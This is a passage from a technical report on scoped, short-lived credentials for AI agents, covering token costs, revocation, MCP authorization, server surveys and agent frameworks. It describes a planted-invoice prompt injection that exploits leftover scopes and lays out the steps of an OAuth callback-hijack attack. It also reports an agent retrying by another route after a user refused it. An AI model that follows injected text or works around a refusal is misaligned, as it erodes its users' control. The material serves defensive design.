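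Amazon Cognito, AWS's login service, charges for every token it issues to a program. The examples in AWS's *Amazon Cognito pricing* use a price of $0.00225 per token. Frontegg, a competitor, lists volume discounts that lower the price to $0.001125 for tokens beyond the first 5 million in a month. If the agents worked around the clock for 30 days, the bill at those prices would be:

| How agents use tickets | Tickets per second | Tickets in 30 days | Charge |
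|---|---|---|---|
| A new ticket for every call | 333 | 864 million | $974,000 |
| Two reusable tickets for reading, and a new ticket for each payment | 23 | 60 million | $70,000 |
| Three reusable tickets | 10 | 26 million | $31,000 |

The middle option assumes that one call in 20 is a payment. A company that ran its own ticket-granting service would avoid the charge per ticket but would have to build and maintain the service. Prices also depend on how the agents connect. AWS's agent platform, AgentCore, provides tokens at no extra charge to agents that use its runtime or gateway, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. AWS still charges for each policy check on a tool call, and reusing a token doesn't reduce the number of checks.

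Reusing tickets sacrifices some security. Each of the three tickets covers about 33 calls in its five minutes, so it can't be limited to a single invoice, vendor and amount, and the API can't reject it the second time it's used. A thief who copies the payment ticket, or an attacker who misleads the agent, could make many payments with it. The ticket-granting service also checks its policy only once every five minutes, so it might not immediately detect that a vendor had lost its approval. Reusing only the read tickets avoids these problems for payments and still removes 93% of the requests.

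### When the ticket-granting service is down

If agents can't work without tickets, an outage at the ticket-granting service stops them even when the API itself is fine. Engineers call such a component a critical dependency. If the accounting API and the ticket-granting service are each available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, the agent can work for:

```text
0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998, or 99.8% of the time
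```

According to Google's *Availability Table*, 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month. Two such services in series allow about 86 minutes. This case is realistic because AWS promises 99.9% availability for Cognito.

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's rule for limiting this effect, which is that each critical dependency should have one more nine of availability than the service that relies on it. A ticket-granting service with 99.99% availability would add about four minutes of downtime a month to the accounting API's 43. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude.

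Running several copies helps, but they share networks, software and policies, so one mistake can stop them all. Three copies with 99.9% availability will therefore all be down at once more often than the billionth of the time expected if they failed independently.

Google had an outage of this kind on June 12, 2025, which began in Service Control, the system that checks API requests against policies and quotas. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers had added new code two weeks earlier. The code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual rollout never tested it, and it lacked proper error handling. When someone made such a change, API requests began to fail. One region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, according to a copy of the report on Ventrata's status page, as engineers limited how quickly tasks restarted to avoid overloading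 underlying systems. Infrastructure that was already running was not directly affected, according to BTW Media.

Agents that already hold valid tickets can likewise continue through a short outage. Suppose tickets last for a time L, agents replace them only when they expire, and the outage lasts for a time T. If the agents' tickets expire at evenly spread times, the average agent loses:

```text
T² / (2L)   if the outage is shorter than the ticket's lifetime
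T − L/2     if it is longer
```

With five-minute tickets, agents lose an average of 24 seconds of access when the service that issues them is down for two minutes, but 37.5 minutes when it is down for 40. If agents renew their tickets halfway through the lifetime, they all keep access through outages of up to two and a half minutes, but the service has to issue twice as many tickets.

Saved tickets don't help an agent that needs a new endpoint or a single-use payment ticket. The company could let the API accept calls without tickets during an outage, which engineers call failing open. Treynor and colleagues compare an exit door, which unlocks in a power failure, with a bank vault, which stays locked. A payments API should reject calls without tickets, like the vault, because otherwise an attacker who caused an outage could pay anyone.

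### Fly.io's token service

The hosting company Fly.io has published an unusually detailed account of running such a system, *Operationalizing Macaroons* (Ptacek, 2025). It describes the company as the internet's largest user of macaroons, which are tokens whose permissions holders can narrow on their own. A server still needs the root key to check a macaroon, so Fly.io had to decide where to keep its root keys and how to access them.

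Fly.io put its tokens in a separate service called `tkdb`, which has about 5,000 lines of code and a small database. The company's main API was the most common cause of outages, and Ptacek didn't want an API failure to stop customers' running apps from using their tokens. Root keys also had to be kept away from complicated code. The service runs on isolated machines in the United States, Europe and Australia. Thousands of Fly.io's machines can use it to check tokens, but only a handful can use it to create them.

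The database is only a couple of dozen megabytes. It stores one root key for each customer organization, and most of the rest is a list of revoked tokens. Narrowing a macaroon adds nothing to it.

Checking tokens could still require a connection across an ocean, so Fly.io's software caches the results. Once a server has verified a macaroon, it can verify any narrower version without contacting `tkdb`. More than 98% of checks use this cache.

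The cache makes revocation harder, because a server might keep accepting a token it checked an hour ago. Fly.io handles this in three steps:

1. The main API sends `tkdb` the random identifier at the start of the revoked macaroon. This cancels that macaroon and every narrower version of it.
2. Other servers regularly ask `tkdb` for new revocations and remove the affected tokens from their caches.
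3. A server that loses contact with `tkdb` for too long deletes its whole cache and accepts nothing until it can check again.

A revoked token can keep working until the server next checks for updates or, if the connection fails, until the server discards its cache. Ptacek doesn't say how long either takes.

The system has gone over a year without an incident that needed an engineer to intervene. It also took a lot of work. The team replaced the first version's messaging system, and one engineer spent a year improving the code.

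Fly.io got less from macaroons' distinctive feature, the ability to narrow a token after it is issued. Its own systems do this often, but customers rarely do. Posts on the company's forum suggest two reasons. In *fly tokens cannot create new tokens*, a customer hadn't found the feature in the documentation on tokens, but praised it after an employee pointed it out. In *Example of token attenuation*, another customer wanted a token for managing certificates that was limited to certain methods and one path, but an employee wasn't sure that caveats worked for certificates yet. Low use may therefore reflect the tools as much as what customers want.

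Fly.io chose not to set an expiry date for most of its service tokens, which running programs use. Instead, it can tie each token to a particular machine, so a copy won't work elsewhere. The token won't expire while a program is working, but an attacker who controls the machine can use it until someone revokes it.

### Short lifetimes or revocation lists

A company can stop a canceled token by waiting for it to expire or by telling every server to refuse it. A revocation list only needs to include canceled tokens that haven't expired, so shorter token lifetimes make the list smaller.

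At the design company Canva, such a list could exceed a million entries, according to Vallis in *Session revocations at scale*. Canva's servers read users' login details from encrypted cookies without querying a database, much as an API server checks a ticket. Each server kept 12 hours of revocations in memory, because every cookie refreshes within that time. Whenever Canva released new software, hundreds of servers restarted and each loaded the list from the same database. Canva now stores the list in compact files that each cover 30 minutes, at 16 bytes per entry, which cut the memory it needs by 87.5%.

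The table applies Canva's rate of about a million revocations per 12 hours to the company with 1,000 agents. Each agent holds three reusable tickets and renews each ticket halfway through its lifetime.

| Ticket lifetime | Tickets per second | Outage that every agent can get through | Longest use after cancellation, with no list | Entries in a revocation list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 1,400 |
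| 5 minutes | 20 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 7,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.7 | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 83,000 |
| 12 hours | 0.14 | 6 hours | 12 hours | 1 million |

A thousand agents would probably produce far fewer revocations than Canva's hundreds of millions of users, so the list would be manageable at any of these lifetimes. Delivering it quickly to every server is harder. Prakash's protocol avoids this by preferring tokens that last less than an hour, with revocation lists as an option for high-security uses. An hour is a long time to leave a misbehaving agent with access to payments, so tickets for payments should either last about a minute or come with a revocation list.

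### When work outlasts its credential

In a January 2026 forum thread, *How to create attenuated token with practical validity longer than 10½ min?*, a Fly.io customer described a program that started and stopped machines as its workload changed. As a precaution, the customer had narrowed the program's token so that it could only read and control machines. The token stopped working after ten and a half minutes, and the customer reported recreating it five or six times with the same result.

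The customer concluded that Fly.io adds a short login check to every narrowed token. But another user narrowed a token in the same way and could still use it 90 minutes later. This user found that Fly.io's command for inspecting tokens ignored a token typed after it and gave no error message. Typing "tomato" instead produced the same validity period of ten and a half minutes. According to the documentation for *fly tokens attenuate*, users must supply the token through the `-t` option or an environment variable. The customer had probably narrowed their own short-lived login token by mistake, though the thread closed without confirming this.

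Even with the right token, a long task needs a way to renew its access. The agent's runtime should request a new ticket before the old one expires, so that the model doesn't have to handle credentials or refused calls. The runtime then needs something that entitles it to the next ticket.

Storing a refresh token beside the ticket is easy, but on some services a thief could use that token for years. On Firebase, Google's app-building platform, refresh tokens expire only when the user's account is deleted, disabled, or undergoes a major change such as a new password, according to Firebase's *Manage User Sessions*. App developers can also revoke them. It is safer for the agent to prove its workload identity again at each renewal, and for the ticket-granting service to record how long Ana has authorized the task to run.

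Clock differences can also interrupt work. If the API server's clock is 20 seconds fast, a 60-second ticket works for only 40 seconds, while a one-hour ticket loses almost nothing. If the clock is 20 seconds slow, the server may refuse a new ticket because it appears to have been issued in the future. Allowing 20 seconds of error prevents both problems but gives a thief 20 more seconds to use a stolen ticket.

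### Writing policies and keeping them current

Before a service can issue narrow tickets, someone has to decide what each agent may do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did this by hand for every tool in AgentCap's tests, but their evaluation doesn't measure how long it took.

The accounting service has 60 endpoints. If an employee needs ten minutes to classify each one, the first version takes ten hours. Combinations add more work, because 60 permissions form 1,770 pairs:

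```text
60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770
```

Nobody needs to review all of these if each agent uses only a few endpoints, and software can check the pairs for conflicts. Such checks are useful even for small policies. Besides the conflict in AgentCap's customer-service policy, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to correct a similar one in their banking policy, which had only 11 permissions.

Policies also need updating whenever an agent's work changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Narrow tickets have the same drawback. If the payments agent is given refunds to handle, it can't process them until someone writes a rule that allows it.

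Changes to the API can block legitimate requests or let harmful ones through. If the accounting service moves payments from `/payments` to `/v2/payments`, every ticket for the old path stops working, which is safe but blocks payments until someone updates the policy. Adding a field to an existing endpoint is more dangerous. Suppose `POST /payments` gains an optional field that sends part of the money to a second account. A policy that checks only the vendor and the total would let an attacker use it, so the server should refuse any field that the policy doesn't mention.

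*Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test of software that limits how much agents spend on language models. One framework, Agent Contracts, did not run in any of the 90 trials because a new version had renamed the fields that set the limits. A company can catch such failures by testing its policies against each new version before agents depend on it.

### People who approve requests

Asking a person to confirm risky requests reduces the need for detailed policies, but people stop reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of them are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

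A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

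Anthropic used the study to support making that classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout.

If Ana had to approve all 50 of the payments agent's invoices each day, she could reach that level of inattention every afternoon. A busy employee may also miss requests altogether. Hartman's broker design would then refuse the agent's request after five minutes, and a supplier would wait for its money.

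Users tired of approval requests often remove the checks. In Anthropic's data, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that allowed practically any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. Some of these users faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

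One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Narrow tickets would block that approach too, unless the agent had a ticket that permitted it.

Fewer, more informative approval requests should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%. Users also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. For the payments agent, Ana could check the day's invoices against the purchase orders in a single list, and get a separate request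 only for a new vendor or an unusual amount.

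## How widely do agents use such credentials today?

By late 2026, agents could get short-lived tokens from many services, but tokens limited to one operation were still uncommon, and many of the servers agents connected to required no credential. Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so this figure indicates wide use but not the number of agents.

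### What MCP's rules require

The Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization* rules, from the revision of July 28, 2026, make authorization optional, so a server that lets anyone use its tools without a token still complies. Remote servers that check their callers should follow the protocol's version of OAuth. Local servers, which run on the user's machine, should instead read credentials from their environment, where malware already looks for keys.

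For remote servers that use OAuth, three rules control where a token works:

- The client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token.
- The server must refuse tokens issued for any other server.
- The server must not pass the client's token on. If it needs to call another API, it has to get a separate token for that API.

These rules bind a token to a server rather than a tool, so a thief can still use it for any tool its scopes permit on that server. The token is also an ordinary bearer token, because the core rules don't require proof of a private key.

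Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that binding a token to an endpoint works only if the authorization server supports it. It recommends, but does not require, that authorization servers issue short-lived tokens, and it doesn't specify how long they should last.

The July revision's authorization changes mainly made logins safer. The ones the Agentic AI Foundation describes help a client confirm which authorization server it is dealing with, but they don't narrow the token the client receives.

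### Tokens that grow during a session

Scopes can narrow an MCP token further. When a server rejects a call that has no token, it should list the scopes the call needs, and the client should request only those. If the server doesn't list any, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to include only the scopes needed for basic use, but a careless operator might include them all.

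An agent that later needs more access goes through what MCP calls step-up authorization:

1. The payments agent has a token for reading invoices and vendors, and tries to create a payment.
2. The server refuses and names the missing scope.
3. The client adds that scope to all the scopes it has requested before, and asks for a new token that covers the whole set.
4. The client retries the payment with the new token.

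The agent's access therefore grows as it works:

```text
read invoice 17    invoices:read
read vendor V-204  invoices:read vendors:read
pay the vendor     invoices:read vendors:read payments:write
```

This rule exists because servers often list only the scope for the current operation, and a client that requested only that scope would lose the permissions it needs for other work. Users might then have to approve the same access repeatedly.

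MCP's step-up procedure has no stage at which the client gives up scopes it no longer needs. After a long session, one bearer token may therefore cover everything the agent has done that day, instead of each operation having a separate ticket. If the agent then reads a malicious invoice, the planted text can make it use permissions left over from earlier tasks. However, MCP lets clients handle a refusal in other appropriate ways, so a developer could keep a separate token for each kind of work.

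### What 7,973 servers did

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the servers operators had deployed in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one mistake.

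| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

At most about 30% of these servers could therefore have been issuing tokens as MCP's rules describe. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how long the tokens lasted or how much access they gave, so the share with narrow, short-lived tokens could be much smaller.

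The 40% figure is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers in a random sample examined by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The survey also counts every server equally, however many users it has, and misses servers on private networks, where many companies run their internal tools.

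*Exposed by Design* (2026), a later audit, found even less use of OAuth, with 91.8% of servers lacking it. Of the 414 servers it tested in depth, 380 had at least one authentication weakness. Since 380 is also 91.8% of 414, many of those weaknesses may be missing OAuth. A server without OAuth can still authenticate clients by checking a fixed key. The two studies' results probably differ because they sampled different servers, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all MCP servers.

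### Flaws in the login process

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth servers in detail, and every one had at least one flaw. These servers weren't a random sample, because the automated tests needed servers that let new programs register themselves, a feature that 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised. The researchers then removed duplicates, broken servers and those that only a company's own staff could use, which left about 5% of the OAuth servers.

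The flaws concern how a program gets a token. In a normal OAuth login, the user approves access in a browser, and the authorization server sends a one-time code to the program's callback address. The program then exchanges the code for a token. PKCE makes the program commit to a secret at the start and reveal it during the exchange, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.

| What the server gets wrong | Servers out of 119 |
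|---|---|
| It lets anyone register a program with any callback address | 114 |
| It doesn't insist on PKCE, or accepts a weaker form | 81 |
| It doesn't show the user the callback address | 72 |
| It accepts a callback address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| It accepts programs that never registered | 12 |
| It uses PKCE with the agent's software, but not when it logs in to another service for the user | 12 |
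| It lets an attacker change a return address carried inside a login to another service | 7 |
| It accepts the same code twice | 6 |
| It omits a random value that ties the end of a login to its start, or uses a predictable one | 3 |

A program flagged possible flaws, and the researchers checked its 379 alerts by hand. They confirmed 325, although the counts for the nine types add up to 335.

The most common flaw allowed an attack on a server that gives coding agents access to error reports from a company's software:

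1. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives an address under the attacker's control as the callback.
2. The attacker sends the victim a login link for that program.
3. The victim logs in on the genuine page and approves the request.
4. The server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker's program started the login and has the secret. Binding the token to a private key wouldn't help either, since the attacker would supply the key. A short lifetime would limit the damage only if the server didn't also issue a refresh token. Narrow scopes would still restrict what the attacker could do.

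Zhou and colleagues confirmed that servers accepted the dangerous requests but didn't take over anyone's account, to avoid harming real users. They reported the flaws to the operators, and nine of them received entries in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities.

MCP's July rules discourage self-registration, keeping it only for compatibility with older authorization servers. The preferred method identifies each program by a web address where its developer publishes a document about the program. The measurement came out in May, before those rules, so it doesn't show whether operators have switched.

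### Agent frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi, whose broker experiment measured how much an attacker could reach through a sub-agent, also checked what developers get by default from three popular agent toolkits and from MCP. They considered four threats: a misled agent that misuses its own access, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. They listed eight features a secure system should have, such as tokens whose permissions narrow with each handoff.

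| What they examined | Method | Threats that the defaults stop | Features out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Read the specification | Token theft, in part | One in full, five in part |

In the LangGraph test, a fixed script replaced the language model and called tools outside its task, and LangGraph ran the calls. The results for CrewAI and AutoGen are less certain because no one ran an attack on either. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which found that LangGraph doesn't check the values in each call by default.

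These results cover only what the toolkits include, so they don't show what companies run. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, and developers can put a broker or a policy check in front of the tools. But if developers follow the defaults, the agent's access is limited only by the credentials they give it.

Dantuluri and Sundi give MCP full credit for only one feature, short-lived tokens. That rating is generous, because MCP only recommends such tokens and does not say how long they should last. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit logs.

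### Access to the models

An agent usually needs one credential to call its language model and others for the services it acts on. The large model providers now offer alternatives to a permanent key for calling the model, but their documentation doesn't show how many customers use them.

| Short-lived credential | Lifetime | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for company software | 1 minute to 24 hours, and 1 hour by default | By default, the same endpoints as an API key |
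| Anthropic, for iPhone and Mac apps | 1 hour | Only the endpoints for sending messages to a model |
| OpenAI, for company software | At most 1 hour | Everything the program's account may use, unless an administrator narrows it |
| Google, for live voice and video in apps | 30 minutes by default, with 1 minute to start | One session of the Live API |

The credentials for company software use workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges an identity token from its own platform for a short-lived token from the model provider. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the tokens Anthropic issues last at most twice the time left on the identity token, with a minimum of one minute. A program with a fresh five-minute identity token from AWS would get a token that lasts at most ten minutes, even if the customer had allowed an hour.

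One-minute tokens are possible but awkward. Anthropic's client libraries start trying to renew a token two minutes before it expires, so a one-minute token is due for renewal as soon as it arrives.

A forgotten API key can also cancel the benefit, because Anthropic's libraries use a key left in the program's environment instead of federation and give no warning. A company could believe it had stopped using permanent keys while its agents still depended on one. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* says that Codex, its coding agent, follows the safer order and uses federation first if both are present. That feature is still in beta.

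OpenAI lets an administrator limit federated tokens to chosen permissions, but OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* explains that tokens have no such limit by default. The tokens also aren't tied to a private key. Even when a program logs in with a certificate, OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately.

Permanent keys are still available, with more controls than before. Anthropic's *Authentication* says that customers choose an expiry when they create a key, from three hours to never, and that an organization can set a maximum lifetime. An Anthropic key can also be limited to one workspace, a section of the customer's account. OpenAI offers finer control by letting users allow or forbid individual endpoints. But OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists full access as the default, and the page for creating keys doesn't show these controls for service accounts, which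 are meant for unattended software.

Google changed its API keys after a security failure. Developers often put Google keys for services such as Maps in the public code of a web page. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* explains that these keys could silently gain access to Gemini, Google's language model. Google then began rejecting older keys that had no restrictions, and announced that Gemini would reject all older keys from September 2026. The replacement keys belong to a service account and by default work only with the Gemini API, which limits them to that API but not to a single endpoint.

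Google's *Ephemeral tokens* describes tokens for live voice and video that a developer's server can issue for a single session and lock to a particular model and settings. Google made them for apps on users' devices and generally advises against using them for connections from a company's own servers, where many agents run.

### Stripe's keys for agents

The payment company Stripe, one of the services agents act on, offers API keys with narrower limits. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, a customer can give a key no access, read access or write access to each type of record, such as customers or disputes. New keys start with no permissions, and Stripe recommends restricted keys especially for AI agents. The *API permissions reference* lists the permission each endpoint requires.

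The limits are still coarser than single endpoints. Write access includes read access, and it covers both creating and deleting records where the API allows them. The keys are also reusable, although Stripe (2026) says customers can set an expiry date and restrict a key to certain network addresses.

Stripe also lets customers label a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. According to Stripe's *API keys*, some of that agent's actions then need a person's approval. The default approval rules cover payouts, refunds and changes to account settings.

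If the accounting service offered the same controls, the payments agent could have a key that lets it read invoices and vendors and create payments, but not change a vendor's bank details. The key would still allow a payment to the wrong vendor, which only a reviewer could catch.
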